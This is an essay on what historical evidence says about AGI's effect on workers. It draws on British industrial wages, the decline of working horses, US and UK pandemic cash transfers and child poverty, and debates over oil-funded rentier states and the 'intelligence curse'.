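The result also depends on which workers the average includes. Around 1770 weavers, farm labourers and building labourers in Lancashire had similar earnings. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Allen finds, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining handloom weavers, while farm labourers had gained little, so an average of the three groups hides large differences. Series of men's wages leave out the women who lost spinning work, and Schneider thinks that loss helps to explain why women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Wage series also don't measure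 living conditions. Manchester quadrupled in size between 1801 and 1851 without adequate sewers or clean water, and one part of it had 33 privies for about 7,100 people. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that weavers also lost the freedom to set their own hours. Some weavers accepted starvation earnings at the loom rather than enter a factory.

Britain's Parliament also legalised unions in 1824, though it soon restricted them again. It limited children's hours in textile mills in 1833, repealed the tariffs that kept bread expensive in 1846, and widened the right to vote in stages. Acemoglu and Johnson think that wages would have lagged for longer without such changes. Allen thinks that cheap American grain and emigration helped raise wages but were not fundamental, since his model can reproduce rising wages from machines and investment alone.

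British wages began their steady rise when most working men still could not vote, which is evidence against the view that political reform started the rise. Reform may still help explain why the rise continued, but there is no Britain without the reforms to compare against. The choice of explanation matters for AGI because investment and unions raised wages only while machines needed people to run them, whereas the right to vote does not depend on that need.

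### The horse

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that new technology might do to workers what it had done to horses. In 1910 horses were still indispensable on farms, on roads and in war. By 1960 they were obsolete in all three, and the number of horses in the United States had fallen by about 85%. Leontief returned to the comparison in 1982, when American unemployment had passed 10%. Unemployment then fell and has mostly stayed well below that level since. Many economists now count the comparison as a failed prediction.

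Before 1900, predictions that new forms of transport would put horses out of work repeatedly proved wrong. From about 1750 England dug canals, along which a horse could pull roughly 50 times the weight it could pull on a road. Some people expected canals to put horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to move more goods. Railways seemed a greater threat, as the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, even the number of horses per person was still growing in 1900.

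The internal combustion engine slowly ended this run. Early tractors were huge and could plough but could not work among growing crops. In 1915 a tractor maker assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. A smaller, general-purpose tractor went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres later let tractors haul loads on roads. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1950 horse numbers were 70% below their peak.

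People who think AGI cannot make human work worthless often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two producers gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that this strongly suggests most workers will still have useful tasks. But the principle does not guarantee that those tasks will earn enough to live on, and working horses were replaced when their work was no longer worth their upkeep.

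Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre ploughed means 10 fewer ton-miles hauled by the tractor and only 5 fewer by the horse, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer has 3 acres to plough and sells any spare hauling.

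| | Tractor alone | Tractor and horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse ploughs | – | 1 acre |
| Tractor ploughs | 3 acres | 2 acres |
| Tractor time left over | two-fifths of a day | three-fifths of a day |
| Hauling sold | 20 ton-miles | 30 ton-miles |

By ploughing one acre, the horse adds 10 ton-miles of hauling, twice what it could haul itself. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, it brings in a dollar a day and the farmer keeps it. Suppose a tractor costs $2 a day to own and run. At 10 cents a ton-mile it earns $5 a day by hauling, so farmers buy more tractors, and competition lowers the price to 4 cents, where hauling just covers the tractor's cost. The horse now brings in 40 cents a day but still costs 60, so the farmer sells it even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

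Horses lost their value in this example because farmers could keep buying tractors. If tractors had been scarce, tractor time would have stayed valuable, and so would a horse that freed some of it. Companies can copy an AI system in minutes, while a new worker takes about 20 years to raise and train. How far pay falls therefore depends on how cheap it becomes to run another AI, including computing power and electricity, and on what people need to live.

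Differences in strengths between workers and machines can slow replacement and keep pay up for a time, but they don't guarantee that pay stays above the cost of living. One defence of human wages is that the horse and the engine were near-perfect substitutes, whereas people and AI differ so much that each will make the other more productive. But horses and engines had different strengths too. In the example above, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, and real horses had the advantage that they could feed themselves on grass and breed their own replacements.

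Lower living costs offer more hope. Tractors needed no hay, and its price fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and hours of the farmer's time, and tractors did little to lower those costs. AGI could cut people's living costs much more broadly, because it could lower the price of medicine, legal advice and building work as well as food, though it could not make more land in London. Whether a worker could live on a falling wage would depend on which fell faster, the wage or the cost of living, and the history of horses shows only that the wage can fall faster.

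The remaining replies point to differences between people and horses. Unlike horses, people own the machines, elect governments, and may pay extra for a human nurse, teacher or musician, much as racegoers still pay to see horses. People can also learn to use new machines. These are good reasons to expect a different outcome for people as a whole. But relying on the first two means accepting Leontief's point about wages and placing hope in ownership and politics instead. Someone who owns no shares and lives under a government that ignores voters would have only the demand for human company and human work to rely on.

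The 85% figure is also a poor forecast of what could happen to people, because owners decided how many horses to breed. Most horses did not go straight from the field to the slaughterhouse. In 1940, when 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor and did not replace them. As with the bootmakers, the number of working horses fell mainly because fewer young ones started work.

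### One event, many numbers

A series of British wages from 1770 to 1900 contains 131 yearly figures, but it is closer to one observation of whether wages recover after machines replace labour on a large scale. The yearly figures are not independent, and historians interpolated many of the early ones. Mechanisation, population growth, war, high bread prices and political reform all occurred within the same few decades, and each could plausibly explain part of the pause in wage growth or its end.

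Spinning, weaving and bootmaking mechanised at different speeds in different places, so comparing them shows more about who loses than the national average can. They suggest that, in the years when AI can do some jobs and not others, fast automation can harm a group for decades if there is little other work nearby, while slow automation mostly shuts out the young. But in all three cases displaced workers, or at least their children, could eventually sell their labour to someone else, so none of them shows what happens when that is no longer possible.

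The history of working horses shows how little a long run of recoveries can prove about the effects of a machine that can do nearly everything. In 1900, someone with perfect figures for English horses could have shown that canals, coaches and railways had all increased demand for them, and could have wrongly dismissed the threat from the internal combustion engine. The human record so far looks much the same. We would expect a run of recoveries if machines always create new work for people, but also if they do so only until a machine arrives that can do nearly everything. The likelihood ratio between these two claims is therefore close to 1, and another century of British wage data would not change it.

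## Recent data on pandemic cash transfers

Economists who study government payments during the COVID-19 pandemic have far better records than exist for the handloom weavers. They can match benefit payments to bank accounts week by week, and the US Census Bureau estimates poverty every year. But the programmes lasted less than two years and replaced income from work that governments had told many people to stop doing. Even with excellent data, economists may therefore learn little from them about an economy in which the work has permanently disappeared.

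### How the money went out

The United States sent most households three payments, known as stimulus cheques, though most arrived as bank deposits. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists the dates and amounts in *Stimulus Checks*.

| Law signed | First payments | Most an adult could get | Number of payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2020 | 10 April 2020 | $1,200 | 168 million | $280 billion |
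| 27 December 2020 | 29 December 2020 | $600 | 152 million | $148 billion |
| 11 March 2021 | 17 March 2021 | $1,400 | 176 million | $410 billion |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Delivery of Economic Impact Payments (EIPs)* (2020), the Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax office, took about two weeks to start sending pandemic payments in 2020, compared with about ten weeks for a similar payment in 2008, although it had a fifth fewer staff in 2020. By 31 May 2020 it had issued 160 million payments. A government that already has records of people's incomes and bank details can pay most households within weeks.

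The IRS was much slower to reach the poorest people. It found people through their tax returns. About 12 million people who earned too little to have to file had to register, usually online, while public libraries were closed. In *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*, Holtzblatt reports that four in ten working-age adults in poverty had not reported a payment by mid-to-late May 2020, compared with about two in ten other eligible adults. More than half of the poor adults without a payment had no bank account. Some people threw away government debit cards because the plain envelopes looked like junk mail. A year later, Treasury inspectors identified as many as 10 million people who might still be owed money.

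These gaps matter for AGI because the IRS relied mainly on records of people's earnings to know where to send the money. If AI did most paid work, fewer people would have a reason to file a return, and the same method would miss more people. The problem looks solvable, though, because the IRS reached most retired and disabled people through Social Security and veterans' records, and a government with time to prepare could build a register that does not depend on wages.

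Congress also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from April to July 2020 and $300 a week from January to September 2021, and it opened the benefits to many self-employed and gig workers. The supplements cost nearly half a trillion dollars. Many states' old computer systems could not calculate a supplement based on each worker's wage, so Congress chose a flat sum, which left most unemployed people with more than their old jobs had paid.

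Britain relied more on subsidising wages. From March 2020 to September 2021, its furlough scheme paid up to 80% of the wages of employees who had no work to do, capped at £2,500 a month. It supported 11.7 million jobs in total and cost about £70 billion. The American equivalent, the Paycheck Protection Program, lent firms about $800 billion and forgave the loans if they kept paying their staff. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2022 that only 23% to 34% of that money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that most of the rest went to business owners and shareholders. Wage subsidies are a poor model for a post-AGI economy because they are meant to hold jobs open until the work comes back.

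### Child poverty before, during and after

The child tax credit gives American parents money through the tax system. Before 2021 it was worth up to $2,000 a child, and families earning less than $2,500 got nothing. The American Rescue Plan, the relief law of March 2021, raised the credit to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older children, and made the full amount available even to parents with no earnings. The IRS paid half of the credit in monthly instalments from July to December 2021, reaching the families of about 84% of American children.

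Child poverty fell from 12.6% in 2019 (Semler, *New Census Bureau data*, 2025) to 9.7% in 2020 and 5.2% in 2021, the lowest on record (Census Bureau, *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty*, 2022). In 2022, after the relief ended, it rose to 12.4%. It was 13.7% in 2023 and 13.4% in 2024 (Children's HealthWatch, *Statement on 2024 Supplemental Poverty Measure Report*), and stayed at 13.4% in 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Poverty in the United States in 2025*, 2026).

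All these figures use the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts tax credits, food aid and stimulus cheques as income and subtracts taxes, medical bills and the costs of working. The official poverty measure counts only cash income before tax, so it barely reflects the largest cash programme in the country's recent history. On that measure, child poverty fell by 0.7 percentage points in 2021. The supplemental figures also have problems, because fewer people answered the survey during the pandemic and the poverty lines for 2019 to 2024 contained coding errors, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected in July 2026. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) finds that the correction lowers the overall rates for 2019 to 2023 by 0.1 to 0.3 points and barely changes the trend.

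The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) uses a computer model of American taxes and benefits to separate the child tax credit's effect on poverty in 2021 from that of other programmes. People often credit the whole fall in poverty that year to the tax credit. The model gives lower poverty rates than the Census Bureau's because it corrects for benefits that people forget to report in surveys.

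| Programmes in place in 2021 | Child poverty in the model |
|---|---|
| No tax credits and no other pandemic programmes | 17% |
| Other pandemic programmes only | 5.7% |
| Also the tax credits that existed before 2021 | 4.5% |
| Also the 2021 expansion of the child tax credit | 2.8% |

The cheques, unemployment supplements and other emergency programmes accounted for most of the fall in child poverty, and the expansion cut it by a further 1.7 points. The expansion's effect looks small partly because the model added it after those programmes, when few children were still poor. Without the other pandemic programmes, the old and new credits together would have cut child poverty by nearly 10 points. The model also assumes that every eligible family received the credits, and it counts them all in 2021 although many families received about half the money in 2022.

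The evidence that the payments as a whole cut poverty is unusually strong. Child poverty fell when the payments began and returned to roughly its old level when they ended, even though employment was recovering. Higher prices also raised the poverty line in 2022, but by far too little to explain why the child poverty rate more than doubled that year.

### Spending and saving

In *Economic Impact Payments and Household Spending during the Pandemic*, Parker, Schild and colleagues (2022) used a government survey of household spending to compare similar families who received cheques of different sizes or none. The average family spent 5% to 16% of the first cheque on everyday goods and services in the three-month period when it arrived. They found similar spending from the second cheque and almost none from the third, but many families did not report those cheques in the survey, so the estimates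 may be too low.

Spending varied widely with savings. Families with less than $2,000 in accessible savings spent the first cheque at about two and a half times the rate of families in the middle third, while those with more than $12,500 hardly changed their spending. By mid-2020 the government had sent about 145 million cheques, whereas employment had fallen by 22 million, so most of the money went to people whose incomes were intact. Parker and colleagues presume that Congress paid so widely because it was quick and practical.

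Economists who used bank or card data found more spending. Cooper and Olivei, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, estimated that people spent 15 cents of each stimulus dollar at first and 66 cents within 16 weeks. Parker and colleagues suspect that such data over-represent poorer people and sometimes record debt repayments as purchases. The longer period must also explain part of the gap, since Parker and colleagues' estimate for the first cheque rises to about 45% when they include the following three months.

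Unemployment supplements went to people who had lost wages, and those people spent more. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, tracked the accounts of customers of the American bank Chase. Some states were so overwhelmed with claims that people who lost their jobs in the same week received benefits at very different times, which created a natural experiment with otherwise similar people. Recipients spent between 27 and 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. Unemployed households normally cut their spending, but while the $600 supplement lasted, they spent more than they had before losing their jobs.

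### Effects on work

Ganong and colleagues also checked whether people with larger benefits were slower to find jobs. A 10% increase in benefits lengthened unemployment by about 1% under the $600 supplement and by 1% to 2% under the $300 supplement, a smaller effect than economists had usually found before the pandemic. The researchers estimate that the supplements account for 5% of the shortfall in employment and more than 20% of the recovery in spending.

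They think about half of the unusually small effect arose because the supplements were temporary and came when few employers were hiring, and the rest came from conditions peculiar to the pandemic, such as firms recalling laid-off staff. A post-AGI economy would also have few jobs, so generous payments could not keep many people from working. But the payments would have to be permanent, and the pandemic data cannot show how people behave when they expect payments for life.

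The same limit applies to the child tax credit. *Child Tax Credit Resources*, a collection of research from Columbia University's Center on Poverty and Social Policy, reports no discernible negative effect on parents' employment. *Employment and Labor Supply Responses to the Child Tax Credit Expansion* also finds none for broad groups, but presents evidence that mothers with relatively little education, whom the change affected most, worked less. The National Academies committee expected a permanent credit to affect employment more than a one-year credit. In its model, a permanent credit close to the 2021 version would cut child poverty from 11.1% to 6.5% before any change in employment. Accounting for lost work shrinks the reductions by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points for nearly all the options the committee considered.

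### The dispute over inflation

In June 2022 American consumer prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise in four decades. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries, where governments had raised household incomes less, and estimated that American relief had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. In 2023 Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, and Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, traced most of the surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods. Critics of the stimulus explanation also point to Britain, where inflation peaked at 11.1% without a general round of cheques, though Britain was more exposed to the price of gas.

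These explanations overlap. Cars and furniture were scarce partly because factories and ports had closed, and partly because people who could not go to restaurants had money to spend on goods instead. Parker and colleagues found some extra spending on durable goods after the first two cheques. If the third and largest cheque raised prices, it probably did so later, as people ran down their savings, which cannot be measured with the study's data. *The Big Tradeoff averted* (2025) argues that governments are likely to overdo a stimulus if they forget that poorer people spend more of each extra dollar, but it lists labour shortages, broken supply chains and oil prices as rival causes of inflation. In the simulated economy of *Post-COVID Inflation & the Monetary Policy Dilemma* (2023), handing out money after a price shock reduces unemployment but causes a spurt of inflation, which is higher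 and lasts longer when the handouts are larger.

Even an agreed figure would be a poor guide to a post-AGI economy. In 2020 governments reduced production by closing workplaces while they kept up people's incomes, and later relief arrived before supply had recovered. Payments push up prices when people try to buy more than the economy can make, and AGI would presumably let it make much more. The effect on prices also depends on how a government funds the transfers. The United States borrowed the money for its cheques, which added to total spending, whereas a tax on the owners of AI companies would mostly move spending from one group to another. Prices could still rise for things that AI cannot produce, especially land in popular cities, so a universal payment might go partly to landlords.

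### Why the payments stopped

Congress made all these programmes temporary. The cheques were single payments, the unemployment supplements expired on fixed dates, and the larger child credit applied only to 2021. About half the states withdrew from the $300 supplement early because their governors thought it kept people from working. Short programmes have lower official cost estimates and attract votes from legislators who would oppose permanent ones, but extending them requires another majority vote.

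The Senate passed the first relief law in March 2020 by 96 votes to none, but the American Rescue Plan passed a year later without any Republican votes. Many Democrats hoped that once families were used to the monthly child credit payments, it would be impossible to stop them. In November 2021 the House voted 220 to 213 for a bill that would have extended the larger credit for a year. Democrats needed all 50 of their senators to pass it, and in December Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced that he would vote against it, citing inflation and the national debt. He had also wanted a work requirement for parents. The payments stopped that month, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

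Public opinion did little to protect the larger child credit. *Direct Stimulus Checks*, from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, describes the cheques as popular with both parties and a deciding factor for many voters in the Georgia elections that gave Democrats control of the Senate. Voters were much more divided over making the credit permanent, and by the time Congress had to decide, many of them worried more about rising prices than about the pandemic. The Roman dole had been hard to abolish, but its recipients lived together within reach of the government, whereas American parents were spread across the country and formed no comparable crowd.

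In 2025 Congress made a larger child tax credit permanent, at $2,200 a child, but kept the link to earnings. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a research group that favours more help for poor families, estimates that about 19 million children do not get the full amount because their parents earn too little. This is a discouraging precedent for an economy with little paid work, because Congress dropped the version that paid people without any. But its members may have preferred the link to earnings because most parents could find jobs, and some might change their minds if that stopped being true.

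### Without a shared emergency

In March 2020 nearly everyone faced the same danger, and governments had closed many workplaces, so few people blamed a waiter for being out of work. AI may reduce work one occupation at a time, over years, while other people's jobs and share prices do well. Employers' main response so far has been to hire fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI, and American unemployment insurance generally pays only people who have lost a job. A graduate who never found one would receive nothing, however large the supplement to benefits. Aid triggered by unemployment figures might also fail to start if graduates settle for worse jobs, because they would count as employed.

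The payments would be small as a permanent income. An adult who received all three cheques got $3,200 in about a year, roughly a fifth of the 2025 poverty line of $16,330 for someone living alone. The cheques cost $837.5 billion, so payments that matched the poverty line might cost about $4 trillion a year, most of what the federal government collects in tax. A much richer economy could afford that more easily if the government found a way to tax it.

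Cash trials give better evidence on longer payments. A research group that Sam Altman helped to fund paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours less a week and were about 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has promised some villages a small monthly payment for 12 years, paid others monthly for a much shorter period, and given others the shorter programme's total as one lump sum. People who got the lump sum generally did better financially than those who got short-term payments, because they could invest in businesses or schooling. Villagers promised 12 years of payments also started more businesses than the short-term group, and they did not work less overall. A short pilot can therefore underestimate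 the effects of a reliable income.

Neither trial tested the politics of a permanent scheme. Donors funded both, so no government had to raise taxes for them and no election could cancel them. Alaska's yearly dividend avoids part of this difficulty because oil revenue funds it. GiveDirectly has moved towards large one-off grants that people can use to build an income. This may work well in rural Kenya, but it depends on people having customers for what they make. People who rely on continuing payments can lose them suddenly, as recipients of American foreign aid did in 2025. Some people working on AI would therefore rather give everyone shares in AI companies, since property is harder for a government to take away than a monthly payment. However, someone short of money may sell their shares for a few dollars before anyone knows what they are worth.

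## Cross-country comparison of states that live on resource income

The US government depends heavily on taxes from parents' work, but Congress still let the larger child tax credit lapse at the end of 2021. Rentier states, which get most of their money from a resource such as oil, depend much less on taxes on work, so pessimists about AGI treat them as a preview of the economy after AGI.

### The intelligence curse

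In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, two writers on AI policy, predicted an "intelligence curse". They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people make money for them and can threaten their power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages earns more when its people are healthy and skilled, so it gains from building schools and keeping courts honest. Companies pay programmers well because they need them. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their revenue from the few companies that owned it. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would no longer profit from preparing their children for jobs.

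Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this motive more than oil has. Rulers of oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and they have some reason to build up other industries because the oil will run out. AI could do the work in all three places, and it would not run out. A government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind countries that did not. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue for warning signs. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

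The argument claims that resource income makes rulers less answerable to their people, and that rulers who do not need their people's work spend little on them. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### Oil and autocracy

The idea of the rentier state goes back to 1970, when Hossein Mahdavy described how oil money had changed Iran. As Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy saw that the Iranian government could grow without taxing its citizens, which left it free to buy off interest groups and suppress dissidents. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation". But Iran's Shah fell in 1979, and the sociologist Theda Skocpol attributed his fall to oil too, arguing that a ruler who lived on oil money had never needed an alliance with any social class. Since the theory can explain both why a ruler survives and why he falls, it needs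 testing on many countries.

Researchers have since published hundreds of tests, which the political scientist Michael Ross reviewed in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015). He concluded that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer, increase some kinds of corruption, and help start civil wars in poor and middle-income countries. Other minerals have no consistent link with autocracy. Among countries that were authoritarian in 1960, or at independence if that came later, none with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had become a lasting democracy by 2008. One analysis pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy.

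Some direct evidence also links taxes to accountability. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia, those in a "taxation" group monitored their officials more closely, while those in a "windfall" group did not.

It is less clear whether rulers of oil states neglect their people, and rentier theory suggests that some will spend heavily to buy support. One study in Ross's review found that non-tax revenue was associated with higher social spending in autocracies and lower taxes on the elite in democracies. Brazilian towns that received more oil money reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing. Ross also cites work suggesting that most of oil's apparent damage to government institutions disappears after allowing for the higher incomes that oil brings, leaving only the harm to democracy.

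The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money. The comparison, which Drago and Laine themselves cite, shows that oil rulers can neglect their people and stay in power, but that some choose not to neglect them.

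### Comparing countries with their own past

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the link between resource income and autocracy. A country might be authoritarian for reasons that predate its oil, so comparing it with Denmark could wrongly suggest that oil was the cause. They therefore gathered data going back to 1800 and followed countries over time. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight where democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

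Both sides could be reading the same history correctly. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers score democracy from 0 to 100 and average the scores of two groups of countries, before and after one group starts earning large sums from oil.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that gain oil income | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| Other countries | 45 | 60 | +15 |
| Gap between them | −20 | −30 | −10 |

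The oil countries started 20 points behind the other countries and ended 30 points behind, so someone who compares the two groups only at the end may blame oil for all 30 points. The oil countries gained 5 points over those years, so someone who compares them only with their own past may decide that oil did no harm. But the other countries gained 15 points. If the oil countries would have gained as much without oil, then oil reduced their gain by 10 points. Nobody can observe what they would have done without oil. Many of them are in the Middle East, and if rulers there resisted democracy for other reasons, the 10 points would overstate the effect of oil.

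Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, made this objection using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Oil countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster. The objection applies to about half of Haber and Menaldo's study. Their other calculations allow for worldwide trends, but Andersen and Ross object that these treat two centuries as a single period. No country produced an economically significant amount of oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few foreign companies took most of the profit. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or made them accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

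Andersen and Ross therefore let the effect of oil change around 1980. Countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The effect is not very large, and its size depends on the year chosen for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score on the 100-point scale by 1 point over five years with the break set at 1980, and by 4.7 points with it set at 1984. Oil accounted for only about 3% of the changes in democracy scores within oil countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross think these models understate the effect because they include democracies, where oil seems to matter less.

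The timing matters for AGI because oil appears to have protected autocrats only after governments gained control of the income from it. If AI companies kept most of the income from AI and governments struggled to tax them, governments would be short of money, unlike the oil states of the 1980s. Drago and Laine also apply their argument to companies, but these studies measure only what happens to governments.

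### Where the debate stands

Fifteen years after Haber and Menaldo's paper, researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, report no consensus on that question but substantial evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. Similarly, *The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, uses data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and finds that greater dependence on resource revenue made an autocracy less likely to become democratic.

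Smith and Waldner think the resource curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico emerged from long dictatorships at the end of the twentieth century. They suggest that oil may even have helped new democracies last in some places.

Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even studies of every country have a selection bias, because oil may have helped some small states to stay independent. Without it, larger neighbours might have absorbed them, and they would not appear in the data. The data would then include small monarchies with oil but not similar ones that lacked it, so oil would look like the cause of their autocracy. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* examines this problem in Brunei, where oil exploration began under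 British rule, long before independence. When Smith and Waldner corrected for the bias, they no longer found evidence of a resource curse.

The newest test is Guyana, a country of about 800,000 people where ExxonMobil found huge offshore oil deposits in 2015. Oil already supplies over 37% of government revenue. Democracy has looked shaky, since the governing party delayed a required election and then, after losing in 2020, refused for five months to accept the result. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other observers and concluded that oil was not the cause. They blame an electoral system that gives the winner nearly everything in a country where people mostly vote by ethnic group. The timing partly supports them, because a president from the rival party suspended parliament in 2014, the year before the discovery. But Guyana has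 earned oil money for only a few years, and Andersen and Ross found that oil's effects build up slowly.

### Norway, the Gulf and Alaska

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It saves its oil revenue in a sovereign wealth fund that invests abroad, and it spends only a small share of the fund each year, mostly on public services. In 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had capable officials, working courts and an inquisitive press. Masi and colleagues (2024) found more generally that income from oil and similar resources weakens a government's ability to collect tax, except where institutions restrain the executive.

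Norway's government also still has a strong interest in educated, employed taxpayers, because oil provides only about 30% of state revenue. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but much weaker evidence that it would do so if most people's labor had no market value.

The Gulf monarchies fit the intelligence curse less well. Their governments provide citizens with free schooling and health care, help with housing, and many well-paid public jobs. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most private-sector work. Most hold temporary permits tied to an employer, and few ever become citizens. If governments looked after people mainly because they needed their work, builders from Nepal and Bangladesh would get the housing and schooling that now go to citizens, whose work the state needs less.

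Eibl and Hertog explain the generosity by rulers' fear of losing power, which leads them to build welfare states when a revolt looks likely. For example, Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that fear of revolt would help people after AGI, since a ruler can withdraw concessions once the danger passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolts easy to crush. If they are right, the Gulf offers little reassurance. Even if they are wrong, Gulf states are generous only to their citizens, and most of the world's people are not citizens of a country with a leading AI company.

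Alaska gives cash to nearly all its residents. The state constitution sets aside part of its oil revenue in the Permanent Fund, and the state has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements*. People serving a felony sentence do not qualify. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are eligible, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, so Alaska treats immigrants very differently than Qatar does.

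Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether Alaska's dividend had made people there work less by comparing the state with a weighted mix of others, chosen to match its earlier employment record. The dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people chose to work less, while others found jobs because Alaskans spent the money locally. Industries that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, did better than those that sell elsewhere. At around $2,000 a person (Peck 2023, *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*), the payment was also far too small to live on. In a post-AGI economy, extra spending might go to businesses that employ hardly anyone, so the jobs it created in Alaska could fail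 to appear.

The dividend has been less secure than its constitutional fund suggests. State law sets the payment by formula, but in 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend like any other spending, and they have not followed the formula since. The formula would have paid each resident about $3,900 in 2025, according to KTOO's *2025 PFD applications are open now through March 31*. For 2026 the governor proposed about $3,600, which would have used up around half of the state's main savings account. Some legislators thought that unwise with oil prices low, and others preferred to fund schools, KTOO reported in *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD*. Alaskans received $1,000 plus $200 towards energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay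 Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

The fund had grown to $91.9 billion and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The dividends cost about $600 million, roughly a sixth of that transfer. Alaska has no state income tax, so a bigger dividend means a new tax or less money for schools and roads. The dividend is so popular that no legislature has dared to abolish it in more than 40 years, but it has still shrunk to a third of what the formula would pay.

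### How far AI resembles oil

Like oil, AI would bring a great deal of money to whoever controls it without employing many people. But oil states have so far existed while most other countries ran on human work. Saudi Arabia can sell oil because people in China and Japan earn wages and spend them on petrol, plastics and plane tickets. It can also hire foreign doctors and engineers, and its citizens can study or work abroad. If AI replaced workers everywhere, governments would have no wage-earning customers abroad and people would have nowhere else to look for jobs. The danger from AI may therefore be greater than the history of oil states suggests. Foreign involvement has sometimes hurt citizens too, since foreign governments have armed and protected some oil-rich autocrats.

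The order of events is more encouraging for rich democracies. In Qatar and Brunei, oil money arrived before independence and paid for much of the new state. The United States had elections, courts and a tax office long before it had AI companies, as Norway did before oil. Ross found mixed evidence on whether oil weakens established democracies, though several studies of local government in democracies found that windfalls keep elected officials in office longer. But democracies developed while governments needed workers and soldiers, and the leverage this gave people may have helped them win reforms. The data include no established democracy where people's work has lost its value, so we cannot tell from it whether elections would be enough without that leverage.

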